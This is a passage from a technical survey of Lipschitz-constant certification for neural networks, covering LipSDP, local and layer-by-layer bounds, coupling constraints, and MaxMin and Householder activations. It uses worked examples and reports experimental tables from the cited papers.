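Approximating that number too closely is known to be NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within a factor below $\sqrt{17/16}$, about 1.031, unless P = NP. The difficulty lies in finding the best pattern, since some input to these networks does produce it. LipSDP runs in polynomial time, so its bound must be at least about 3% too high for some of these networks, again unless P = NP.

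The three-neuron example above is the same problem for a triangle. The squared length of the gradient is half the number of edges between active and inactive neurons. Splitting the neurons into these two groups cuts at most two of the three edges, but the relaxation allows a value of 2.25.

The problem remains hard for networks with one input and one output if they may have many layers. The function $g(x) = \max(0,2x) - 2\max(0,2x-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it $n$ times gives a zigzag with $2^n$ linear pieces. Li and colleagues match each piece to one true-or-false assignment of $n$ logical variables, and build a network whose Lipschitz constant determines how many of a given list of two-variable conditions can hold at once. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz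 constant of such networks within a factor below $22/21$, about 1.048.

Jordan and Dimakis prove a much stronger limit for the maximum norm. They assume that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, cannot be solved in less than exponential time (the exponential time hypothesis). Under this assumption, the factor that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network.

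This does not contradict the factor of 1.783 that Wang and colleagues found, because that factor is relative to $L_{\text{formal}}$ and covers only one hidden layer. The true constant can be far smaller than $L_{\text{formal}}$, and no fast method is guaranteed to detect this. But these are all worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier, judging by the first rows of the table.

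### Changing the norm

Many robustness requirements limit how much each pixel can change, so they use the maximum norm. For inputs with $n$ entries, changing the input norm from Euclidean to maximum multiplies the bound by $\sqrt n$, which is 28 in the earlier MNIST example.

This conversion is exact only if the worst direction changes every entry by the same amount. For the function $f(x) = x_1$ on 784 inputs, both constants are 1, but the conversion gives 28. Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula for converting between norms, but they don't state that their derivation requires an input $q$-norm with $q \ge 2$ and an output $p$-norm with $p \le 2$. With the maximum norm for both input and output, the formula would give a factor of 1, yet $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ has Euclidean constant 1 and maximum-norm constant $\sqrt2$.

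Wang and colleagues avoid the conversion by building the maximum norm into the program. In the notation used here, their change amounts to replacing $\rho I$ by a diagonal matrix with its own unknown $\tau_j \ge 0$ for each input entry, and minimising the sum of the $\tau_j$. The certificate then proves

$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \sum_j \tau_j\,\Delta x_j^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_j\tau_j\Big)\max_j\Delta x_j^2 ,$$

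so the square root of the sum is the bound. For $f(x) = x_1$, the solver can set $\tau_1 = 1$ and all the others to zero, which gives the correct value of 1.

### One constant for every input

Even an exact global constant can be pessimistic for a particular input, because it describes the worst pair of inputs anywhere. The network $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,1-x)$ has constant 2, but only because its slope is 2 between $-1$ and 1. If an input of 10 moves by up to 9 in either direction, the output moves by the same amount as the input. A safe radius computed from the global constant can therefore be half the true radius.

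Splittgerber measured this effect on the larger wine network with MaxMin. The network's exact constant is 4.23 over all inputs, but 3.32, or 22% less, when every input entry lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. It rises to 3.61 for limits of $\pm0.2$ and 4.12 for $\pm0.4$, and reaches the global value at $\pm1$. A certificate restricted to a region around the input can recover this difference, but no improvement to a global program can.

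## Tighten the bound by restricting the inputs

A classifier's safe radius around an image depends only on how the network behaves near that image. Restricting the inputs to a region around the image limits each neuron's pre-activation to a shorter range, over which the activation function's slopes often span a much narrower interval. Hashemi and colleagues use these narrower intervals to write local incremental quadratic constraints, which hold for every pair of inputs in the region but may fail outside it.

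### The local procedure

1. Choose a region of inputs, usually a box or a ball around one input.
2. Going through the layers in order, compute a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on every neuron's pre-activation for inputs in the region.
3. Replace each neuron's slope interval with the range of the activation function's derivative between $l$ and $u$.
4. Solve the LipSDP program with the new intervals.

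If the inputs lie in a box with centre $c$ and vector of half-widths $r$, the first layer's pre-activations lie within $|W_0|\,r$ of $W_0c+b_0$, where $|W_0|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, if a neuron has weights 3 and $-4$ and each input can move by up to 0.1, its pre-activation can move by up to 0.7 in either direction.

For later layers, the simplest method is interval arithmetic. If the activation function never decreases, a neuron's output lies between $\phi(l)$ and $\phi(u)$. These limits form a new box, and the same formula applies to the next weight matrix. These bounds are valid but can be too wide, because the box treats the neurons as independent. Suppose $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and a second-layer neuron receives $\max(0,x+2)-\max(0,x+1.5)$. This difference is always 0.5, so the neuron is always active. Interval arithmetic gives a range from $-1.5$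 to 2.5, which doesn't show whether the neuron is active.

A method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 can avoid this loss. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines and substitutes the resulting linear expressions back to the network's input. In the example, the lines coincide with the ReLUs, and the method gives a difference of exactly 0.5. Hashemi and colleagues adapt this method, but their algorithm goes back only one layer, to the box of pre-activations. Interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of a non-decreasing activation function over that box, so their algorithm cannot improve on it for such functions.

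The third step is simple for a ReLU. Its slope is 1 if $l \ge 0$, 0 if $u \le 0$, and otherwise anywhere in $[0,1]$. For a hyperbolic tangent with pre-activations between 1 and 2, the slope interval shrinks from $[0,1]$ to $[0.07,\,0.42]$.

If the diagonal matrices $A$ and $B$ contain the lower and upper ends of the neurons' intervals, the condition for one hidden layer becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I - 2W_0^\top ABT\,W_0 & W_0^\top (A+B)T \\ T(A+B)W_0 & -2T + W_1^\top W_1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

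The biases affect this matrix only through $A$ and $B$.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, state that narrower intervals never increase the program's optimal bound. This is correct, but their proof keeps the same weights, which may not be enough. For one neuron with slopes in $[0,1]$, the weight 1 certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1. If the interval shrinks to $[0.5,\,1]$, the weight 1 no longer certifies this bound, but the weight 2 does, because

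$$2\big(\Delta w-\tfrac12\Delta v\big)(\Delta v-\Delta w) = \Delta w(\Delta v-\Delta w) - (\Delta v-\Delta w)^2 .$$

The narrower constraint with twice the weight equals the old constraint minus a square, so it excludes at least as much.

### Neurons with only one possible slope

When a ReLU is always on or always off in the region, its slope interval contains a single number $c$. Its output change is then exactly $\Delta w = c\,\Delta v$, and the slope constraint becomes

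$$-(\Delta w - c\,\Delta v)^2 \ge 0 ,$$

which always holds with equality. Multiplying zero by a negative number still gives zero, so Hashemi and colleagues let the weights of such neurons take either sign. A negative weight never helps, however. The neuron contributes $-2\lambda(\Delta w-c\,\Delta v)^2$ to a quadratic form that must never be positive, so increasing $\lambda$ can only make the condition easier to satisfy.

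The network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x) = x$, whose global bound is 2, shows the effect. On the interval $[0.1,\,1]$ the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so their slopes are 1 and 0. If the input changes by $a$, the neurons' outputs change by $b_1$ and $b_2$, and both neurons have weight $\lambda$, the condition is

$$\rho a^2 + 2\lambda(b_1-a)^2 + 2\lambda b_2^2 \;\ge\; (b_1-b_2)^2 \quad\text{for all } a, b_1, b_2 .$$

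By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest possible $\rho$ is $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$ for $\lambda > 1$. The certified bound, $\sqrt{\rho}$, is 1.054 for $\lambda = 10$ and 1.005 for $\lambda = 100$. It approaches the true constant, 1, as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite $\lambda$ reaches it. Substituting $b_1 = a$ and $b_2 = 0$ before solving leaves only $\rho a^2 \ge a^2$, which gives a bound of exactly 1 without large weights.

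Pre-activation limits can tighten the bound even when the inputs are unrestricted. In the earlier example of Kuang and colleagues, $y = \max(0,1000x)$ followed by $z = \max(0,-1000y)$, the second neuron's pre-activation is never positive. Fixing its slope at 0 reduces the bound from $10^6$ to the true value, 0.

A small region does not guarantee a better bound. If the identity network's region includes numbers on both sides of zero, however close to zero, both neurons can switch and the bound returns to 2. Splitting the region at zero gives each part a bound of 1. The whole interval then also has a bound of 1, because we can cut any path between the parts at zero and bound each piece separately.

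### When one of the two inputs is known

Certifying a safe radius only requires comparing the given image with its neighbours, not every pair of neighbours with each other. Hashemi and colleagues' definition allows the two inputs to come from different sets, but they work out the activation constraints only for equal sets. Fixing one input can narrow the slope interval of a neuron that may switch.

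Suppose a ReLU has pre-activation $v_0 > 0$ at the image, and its pre-activation has a lower limit $l < 0$ over the region. The chord from $v_0$ to any other possible pre-activation has slope at least $v_0/(v_0-l)$. If instead $v_0 < 0$ and the upper limit is $u > 0$, the slope is at most $u/(u-v_0)$.

For the identity network, with $x_0 = 0.5$ fixed and the other input between $-0.1$ and 1.1, the first neuron's slopes lie in $[5/6,\,1]$ and the second's in $[0,\,1/6]$. The network's output can therefore change by at most $7/6$ times the distance from $x_0$. If both inputs could vary over this range, the bound would be 2.

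### The MNIST experiment of Hashemi and colleagues

Hashemi and colleagues applied the local procedure to one image and the ReLU classifier described earlier, with layer sizes 784–100–50–50–10. They allowed every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $L(\varepsilon)$ be the certified bound over this box. For this image, the score margin divided by $\sqrt2$ is 11.1427, so the label cannot change if

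$$\sqrt{784}\;L(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon \;<\; 11.1427 .$$

The safe radius depends on $L(\varepsilon)$, but $L(\varepsilon)$ is valid only within the box used to compute it. A bound from a much smaller box would suggest a larger radius, but it would not apply that far from the image. Since the left side grows with $\varepsilon$, Hashemi and colleagues used bisection to find the value at which the two sides are equal. Bisection tests the midpoint of an interval known to contain the solution, keeps the half that still contains it, and repeats.

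| Bound used | Certified Lipschitz bound | Certified change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.3764 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.7529 | 0.0589 |

In an early result from 2020, restricting the inputs multiplied the certified radius by 2.13 and raised it above 0.05, the perturbation size used in training. The result covers only one image and one network, so it doesn't show how large the gain usually is.

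The factor $\sqrt{784} = 28$ makes both certified radii small. It is exact only if the worst direction changes all pixels equally. If the network is sensitive mainly to a few pixels, the true safe change per pixel can be much larger than the certified radii.

The local certificate also doesn't cover every perturbation that the global one does. The global bound certifies every change with a Euclidean norm below 0.775, including a change of 0.5 to a single pixel, which lies far outside the local box.

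The same paper compares the local program with Fast-Lip, which Luo and colleagues describe as bounding gradient norms by analysing the activation patterns of ReLU networks. On a random ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the local program gave the smaller bound.

### Refining the slopes layer by layer

The local procedure above computes all pre-activation limits before it solves the program. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by Xu and Sivaranjani, computes them while solving it and uses the certificate for the earlier layers to help narrow the range of slopes in the next layer. It extends ECLipsE, which also works layer by layer.

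After $k$ layers, the method has a positive definite matrix $G_k$ such that

$$\Delta x_k^\top G_k\,\Delta x_k \le \lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2$$

for every pair of inputs in the region. At the start, $G_0 = I$. If a neuron in the next layer has the weight vector $w$, its pre-activation changes by at most

$$|w^\top\Delta x_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{w^\top G_k^{-1}w}\;\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert .$$

For a ball of radius $\delta$, the pre-activation of a neuron with weight vector $w$ stays within $\delta\sqrt{w^\top G_k^{-1}w}$ of its value at the centre. In the first layer, if the ball has radius 0.1, the pre-activation of a neuron with weights 3 and 4 can change by at most 0.5 in either direction. These limits determine the new slope intervals. The method then chooses the layer's multiplier, computes $G_{k+1}$ and moves to the next layer.

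The method has three variants. Acc gives every neuron its own weight, Fast uses one weight per layer, and CF calculates that weight from a formula without a solver. In Acc, the weights of neurons with a fixed slope (only one possible value in the region) could grow without limit and cause numerical errors. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore solve for the other neurons' weights first, then give the fixed-slope neurons a moderately large weight. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is affine in the region, and the method merges it with the next one.

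Some of the slope formulas printed in the paper are wrong and could produce false certificates. For a hyperbolic tangent, the formula takes the upper slope to be the derivative at whichever end of the interval is closer to zero. On $[-1,\,2]$ this gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. For the ELU, which equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $\gamma(e^z-1)$ for negative $z$, the formula gives a constant slope of $\gamma$ for all negative pre-activations, although the true slope falls towards zero as $z$ decreases. With the usual choice $\gamma = 1$, every ELU would then have slope 1, and the bounds would be the same for every region. The published ELU results for MNIST vary with the region, so the code apparently uses other slope intervals.

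### Accuracy and run time

Xu and Sivaranjani tested 20 small random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs, using a ball of radius 1. The table shows the networks with 60 neurons per hidden layer.

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron, global | Acc, local | Time, LipSDP-Neuron | Time, Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.235 | 4 s | 6 s |
| 10 | 2.446 | 0.581 | 28 s | 16 s |
| 15 | 16.205 | 28.264 | 101 s | 41 s |
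| 20 | 1.615 | 3.830 | 211 s | 55 s |
| 25 | 7.947 | 0.002 | 417 s | 36 s |

Acc is faster on the deeper networks, but in 11 of the 20 networks its local bound is larger than the global LipSDP-Neuron bound, even though it covers a smaller region. Solving one layer at a time fixes the early weights before the later layers are known, and this can loosen the bound more than the narrower slope intervals tighten it. A global bound is valid in every region, so a user who can run both calculations can take the smaller result. Xu and Sivaranjani did not compare their method with the full local program of Hashemi and colleagues, so it is unknown how much solving layer by layer loosens the bound when the slope intervals are the same.

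For networks too deep for the full program, they compared their method with a version of LipSDP that splits the network into groups of 10 layers and multiplies the groups' bounds. On an ELU network with 70 layers and 120 neurons per layer, this version gave a bound of 32,328 in 1,604 seconds, using three parallel workers. Acc gave 4,764 in 1,431 seconds, Fast gave 52,767 in 352 seconds, and CF gave about 28 million in 3.4 seconds. The norm product was about $8\times10^{14}$.

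They also used Fast to compute safe Euclidean radii for 20 MNIST images on a network trained to have small derivatives. The mean radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the radius from the norm product. Restricting the inputs accounts for the smaller part of this improvement. In a ball of radius $1/2$, the bound was already 59.96 for every image, compared with a norm product of 236.4, an improvement by a factor of 3.94. Smaller regions increased the mean radius by a further factor of 1.56.

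Here too, a certified radius cannot exceed the radius of the region used to compute the bound. For the first image, the bound in a ball of radius $1/64$, or 0.0156, gives a ratio of 0.0197, but the certified radius is only that of the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani tested eight fixed region sizes rather than using bisection, and for 8 of the 20 images the reported radius equals one of those sizes. Bisection could have increased these radii somewhat. But an attack that searched within a distance of $1/2$ succeeded on only 4.25% of the test images, so most images probably have safe radii far larger than the certified ones.

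### Large regions and loose pre-activation limits

As the region grows, more neurons can take their full range of slopes, and the local bound approaches the global one. Hashemi and colleagues observed this in random hyperbolic tangent networks of several widths and depths. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained a bound of 78.71 on the ball of radius $1/2$ around each of 20 images, and almost the same bound at radius $1/8$. At radius $1/256$, the bounds ranged from 14.6 to 21.1, depending on the image.

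In deep networks, the change can be abrupt. Xu and Sivaranjani computed bounds around one input of a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs each. The gradient norm at that input, which is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, was 0.0015.

| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 | 2,201,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 11,970,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 67,540 | 6,010,000 |
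| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2,672,000 |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 600,800 |

Shrinking the radius from $1/5$ to $1/25$ reduces the Acc bound by a factor of more than nine million. This is probably because narrow limits in one layer fix the slopes of many neurons, which lowers the sensitivity bound and so narrows the limits in the next layer. Loose limits in an early layer leave more slopes undetermined, and the limits then become looser with every layer.

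CF never reaches the accurate range in this experiment. To obtain its formula, it extends every interval of non-negative slopes down to zero, so a neuron whose slope is known to be 1 again has the interval $[0,1]$. This discards much of the information the small region provides.

Kuang and colleagues point out that propagated limits become uninformative over large regions, while for sufficiently small radii one can compute local Lipschitz constants in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. For example, if no pre-activation of a ReLU network is exactly zero at an input, then no neuron switches in a small enough ball around that input, and the local Lipschitz constant is the norm of a single matrix. The hard cases are regions of intermediate size, where many neurons can switch but most combinations of their slopes still cannot occur.

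## Add constraints that couple neurons, and avoid the invalid ones

The standard program has one slope constraint for each neuron and none that relate different neurons, which is part of why its bound is loose. In the earlier example with three neurons at 120 degrees, no weights on the separate constraints could bring the bound down to the true constant. A constraint that involves several neurons at once can give a tighter bound, but such constraints are easy to get wrong, and the one published with LipSDP in 2019 is invalid.

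### The multiplier of LipSDP-Network

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third version of their program, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate. It adds a term for every pair of neurons to the multiplier:

$$T = \sum_i \lambda_{ii}\,e_ie_i^\top + \sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top, \qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

The first sum is the usual diagonal multiplier. For slopes in $[0,1]$, each term of the second sum amounts to the claim

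$$(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big((\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)-(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

In words, the gap between two neurons' output changes is supposed to lie between 0 and 1 times the gap between their pre-activation changes.

In 2020, Pauli and colleagues found two ReLUs that violate this. The pre-activations move from $(-1.5,\,0)$ to $(0,\,1)$, so $\Delta v = (1.5,\,1)$. The outputs move from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so $\Delta w = (0,1)$. The first pre-activation rises more than the second, yet only the second output changes. The quadratic form is twice the product above, so it equals $2\cdot(-1)\cdot(0.5+1) = -3$. The paper gives $-2$, the value for a starting point of $(-1,\,0)$. Either negative value disproves the claim.

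Pauli and colleagues also constructed a network for which the program returns a false certificate. It has two hyperbolic tangent neurons, with

$$W_0 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad b_0 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad b_1 = -0.5 ,$$

so that $f(x) = \tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ this function stays within 0.0843 of the cosine. It falls from 1.02 at $x=0$ to 0.46 at $x=1$, and its steepest slope is about 0.93.

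Now choose the coupling term alone, $T = (e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$. Since the two entries of $W_0$ are equal, $TW_0 = 0$. The product $W_1^\top W_1$ happens to equal $T$. The LipSDP condition becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho & 0 \\ 0 & -2T+W_1^\top W_1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -\rho & 0 \\ 0 & -T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 ,$$

which holds for every $\rho > 0$. The program therefore "certifies" Lipschitz bounds arbitrarily close to zero for a function that clearly varies.

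In this network both pre-activations always change by the same amount, $-\Delta x$. The false constraint forces the two neurons' outputs to change equally, and equal changes cancel when $W_1$ combines them. But when $x$ moves from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output falls by 0.20 and the second's by 0.76. With a diagonal multiplier, the closed form $\max(P,N)$ for networks with one input and one output gives a bound of 1, which is valid and close to the true constant.

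The false answer, zero, equals the naive lower bound, $\lVert W_1W_0\rVert$. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost coincide with this norm in experiments, but that is not evidence that the bounds are accurate. If every neuron has slope 1, all the coupling constraints hold with equality, so the program can never return less than the norm. It can return exactly the norm even when the true constant is much larger, as it does here.

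The error also affects trained networks. It produced an invalid bound in Splittgerber's bicycle rental example. Code that includes this version should not be used for certification, even if its bounds look plausible.

### Where the proof fails

The proof by Fazlyab and colleagues starts from a true statement about a single run. Let $w_i = \varphi(v_i)$ for every neuron, with $\varphi(0)=0$. The points $(v_i,w_i)$ and $(v_j,w_j)$ lie on the same graph, so the chord between them has a slope in $[0,1]$:

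$$(w_i-w_j)\big((v_i-v_j)-(w_i-w_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

The chord from each point to the origin gives one more inequality per neuron. Adding all these inequalities with non-negative weights gives a valid constraint on $v$ and $w$ for every $T$ in the 2019 set.

To compare two runs, the proof fixes the pre-activations $v'$ of one run and describes neuron $i$ by the shifted function

$$\tilde\varphi_i(\delta) = \varphi(v'_i+\delta)-\varphi(v'_i) .$$

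Every shifted function passes through the origin and has slopes in the same interval as $\varphi$. The proof then applies the single-run result to the shifted functions. But that result requires every neuron to have the same function, and the shifted functions differ when the neurons start from different pre-activations.

The ReLU pair shows this. The first neuron starts at $-1.5$, so its shifted function is $\max(0,\delta-1.5)$. The second starts at 0, so its shifted function is $\max(0,\delta)$. The points to compare, $(1.5,\,0)$ and $(1,\,1)$, lie on different graphs, and the line through them has slope $-2$.

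The coupling is valid if one of the two runs stays at an equilibrium where every pre-activation is zero, because the shifted functions are then all equal to $\varphi$. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this kind of coupling to prove that trajectories return to zero. They allow non-symmetric multipliers, provided that the off-diagonal entries are at most zero and no row or column has a negative sum. Control theorists call such matrices doubly hyperdominant.

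That proof compares each trajectory only with the equilibrium. The coupling also does not automatically carry over to another equilibrium. If the neurons have different pre-activations there, their deviations again follow different shifted functions. The single-run inequality still holds for the actual values of $v$ and $w$, but replacing those values with differences repeats the 2019 error.

### All valid constraints for ReLUs

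For a single ReLU, the S-lemma implies that no other incremental quadratic constraint improves on the slope constraint. Several ReLUs together satisfy further constraints, and *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes all of them.

They separate each pre-activation into its sign and its size. Let $u_1 \ge 0$ contain the absolute values of the pre-activations in one run, and let $D_1$ be a diagonal matrix with their signs, $1$ or $-1$. The pre-activations are then $D_1u_1$. The ReLU keeps the positive ones and sets the rest to zero, so its outputs are $\tfrac12(I+D_1)u_1$. With $D_2$ and $u_2$ for the other run,

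$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix} = H\begin{bmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{bmatrix} D_1 & -D_2 \\ \tfrac12(I+D_1) & -\tfrac12(I+D_2) \end{bmatrix} .$$

The entries of $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be any non-negative numbers. A matrix $M$ therefore defines a valid incremental quadratic constraint exactly when, for every choice of signs, $x^\top H^\top MHx \ge 0$ for all vectors $x$ with non-negative entries. A symmetric matrix with this property is called copositive.

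Copositivity is a weaker requirement than having no negative eigenvalue. The slope constraint of one ReLU already needs the weaker version. Suppose the neuron is active in the first run and inactive in the second. Then $\Delta v = u_1+u_2$ and $\Delta w = u_1$, and the slope constraint becomes

$$2\,\Delta w(\Delta v-\Delta w) = 2u_1u_2 .$$

This is never negative for non-negative $u_1$ and $u_2$, but its matrix has the eigenvalue $-1$.

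The coupling in LipSDP-Network fails the same test. Suppose the pre-activations of two neurons both rise, and let $t_i = \Delta w_i$ and $r_i = \Delta v_i-\Delta w_i$. These four numbers can take any non-negative values. The claimed constraint is $2(t_1-t_2)(r_1-r_2) \ge 0$, which fails for $t_1 = r_2 = 1$ and $t_2 = r_1 = 0$.

With $n$ neurons there are $4^n$ choices of signs, and each gives one copositivity condition on a matrix with $2n$ rows. Checking $2^{n-1}$ of these conditions is enough, because the choices with $D_2 = -D_1$ already produce every possible pair $(\Delta v,\Delta w)$, and reversing all the signs gives the same condition. For 200 neurons, that is still about $8\times10^{59}$ conditions.

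Each condition is also hard to check by itself, because testing copositivity is co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore use a standard relaxation that requires $H^\top MH$ to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, so the certificate remains valid, and a semidefinite program can handle the condition. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows is such a sum, but some with five rows are not. For incremental constraints, the relaxation is therefore guaranteed to be exact only for one or two neurons.

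The complete set also applies to activation functions other than ReLU. Two suitable inputs for each ReLU can produce any combination of chord slopes between 0 and 1. An incremental constraint that holds for all pairs of ReLU inputs therefore holds for every activation function with slopes in $[0,1]$, including the hyperbolic tangent.

### What valid coupling can gain

Two neurons and two inputs are enough to show a gain. Let $p$ and $q$ be unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and take

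$$f(x) = \max(0,p^\top x)+\max(0,q^\top x) .$$

Its non-zero gradients are $p$, $q$ and $p+q$, which all have length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP-Neuron returns $\sqrt{9/8}$, about 1.061, as it did for three neurons. If the pre-activations change by $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the outputs by $b_1$ and $b_2$, the following constraint is valid for any two ReLUs:

$$\tfrac43\big(a_1^2+a_1a_2+a_2^2\big) \;\ge\; (b_1+b_2)^2 .$$

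To prove it, fix $a_1$ and $a_2$. The right side is largest when each $b_i$ is either 0 or $a_i$. If $b_1 = a_1$ and $b_2 = 0$, the left side exceeds the right by $(a_1+2a_2)^2/3$, and swapping the neurons gives a similar square. If $b_1 = a_1$ and $b_2 = a_2$, the difference is $(a_1-a_2)^2/3$. If both $b_i$ are zero, the right side is zero and the left side is non-negative. In this network the left side equals $\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$, so the constraint proves the exact bound of 1.

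For a network of any depth, the complete set can bring the bound as close as desired to $L_{\text{formal}}$, the largest norm over all combinations of slopes. For any $\rho > L_{\text{formal}}^2$, the inequality $\rho\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 \ge \lVert\Delta f\rVert^2$ holds whenever each neuron has a slope in $[0,1]$ and the pre-activation changes fit the weights. Changes that don't fit the weights may violate it, but adding a large enough multiple of the squared misfit to the left side restores it. This gives one valid constraint on all the neurons together. The misfit is zero in the actual network, so the constraint proves the bound $\sqrt\rho$.

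Coupling can therefore remove the looseness that the S-procedure introduces, apart from any due to the copositivity relaxation. It cannot bring the bound below $L_{\text{formal}}$, so the identity network's bound stays at 2. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the factor of 1.253 that Wang and colleagues derived means that coupling can lower the LipSDP-Neuron bound by at most about 20%.

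Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the complete set on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs.

| Constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope constraints only | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Slope constraints and simple pair constraints | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, relaxed | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the last bound is exact to the digits shown. Checking the activation patterns by hand gives the same value for $L_{\text{formal}}$.

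The example is close to a worst case of the kind just described. Multiplying each first-layer neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives two vectors of length 0.80, almost exactly 120 degrees apart, so the improvement factor, 1.060, is close to $\sqrt{9/8}$. Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe the example as academic, and we can't tell from it how much a trained network would gain.

The simple pair constraints in the table are an attempt to avoid the exponential number of conditions. For any two ReLUs,

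$$(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_i\,\Delta w_j \;\ge\; 0 .$$

If the two pre-activations change in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are non-negative. If they change in opposite directions, then $\Delta w_i\Delta w_j \ge \Delta v_i\Delta v_j$, and the left side is at least $\Delta v_i^2+\Delta v_j^2$. A network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ such constraints, so they require far less computation than the complete set. But they did not improve the bound in this example, and the paper gives no other network where they do.

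### MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations

Some activation functions couple neurons by design. MaxMin takes two pre-activations and returns the larger followed by the smaller. GroupSort divides a layer into groups of equal size and sorts each group. A Householder activation has a unit vector $h$, which training can adjust, and reflects its input whenever the input lies on one side of the plane perpendicular to $h$:

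$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } h^\top x > 0, \\ x-2hh^\top x & \text{if } h^\top x \le 0 . \end{cases}$$

With $h = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, this is MaxMin. Researchers use these functions in networks with small Lipschitz constants because their derivatives preserve the length of a gradient, whereas an inactive ReLU reduces it to zero.

All three have Lipschitz constant 1, but they do not satisfy slope constraints neuron by neuron. For example, when the MaxMin input changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$, the first output rises from 1 to 2 although the first input stays the same.

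Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, first consider rewriting MaxMin with two ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2), \qquad \min(x_1,x_2) = x_2-\max(0,x_2-x_1) .$$

LipSDP then gives $\rho = 2$, a bound of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. The slope constraints allow both ReLUs to have slope 1 at once, and a change of 1 in $x_1$ then changes the output by $(1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$. In MaxMin itself, the two ReLUs have opposite inputs, so their chord slopes always add up to 1. Coupling constraints cannot enforce this, because the slopes no longer always add up to 1 once the ReLUs have biases.

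Pauli and colleagues instead treat each group as a unit and use two facts about sorting. It never increases the Euclidean distance between two vectors, and it preserves their sums. For one group, let $s_v$ and $s_w$ be the sums of the entries of $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$. Their constraint is equivalent to

$$\lambda\big(\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2-\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2\big) + \gamma\,(s_v^2-s_w^2) + 2\nu\,s_w(s_v-s_w) + 2\tau\,s_v(s_w-s_v) \;\ge\; 0$$

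with $\lambda\ge0$. The weights $\gamma$, $\nu$ and $\tau$ may have either sign, because the terms they multiply are zero when $s_v = s_w$. For a Householder activation, the component of the input perpendicular to $h$ passes through unchanged, and this component takes the place of the sum.

Pauli and colleagues conclude that rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs is too conservative, but this is true only of the rewriting with two ReLUs. One ReLU is enough for any Householder activation:

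$$\phi(x) = x+2h\max(0,-h^\top x) .$$

Let $z$ be the change in $-h^\top x$ between two runs and $r$ the change in the ReLU's output. Then $\Delta\phi = \Delta x+2hr$, and expanding the square gives

$$\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta x\rVert^2-4\,r(z-r) .$$

The slope constraint of the ReLU is $r(z-r)\ge0$, which gives a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1. Written with a ReLU, the two outputs of MaxMin are $x_1+\max(0,x_2-x_1)$ and $x_2-\max(0,x_2-x_1)$. Both use the same ReLU, so their sum is always $x_1+x_2$.

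Pauli and colleagues tested their group constraint on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The table gives Euclidean bounds. Layer counts include the output layer, and the sampled gradients come from 200,000 random inputs.

| Layers, units per layer | Largest sampled gradient | Group constraint | Two-ReLU rewriting | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
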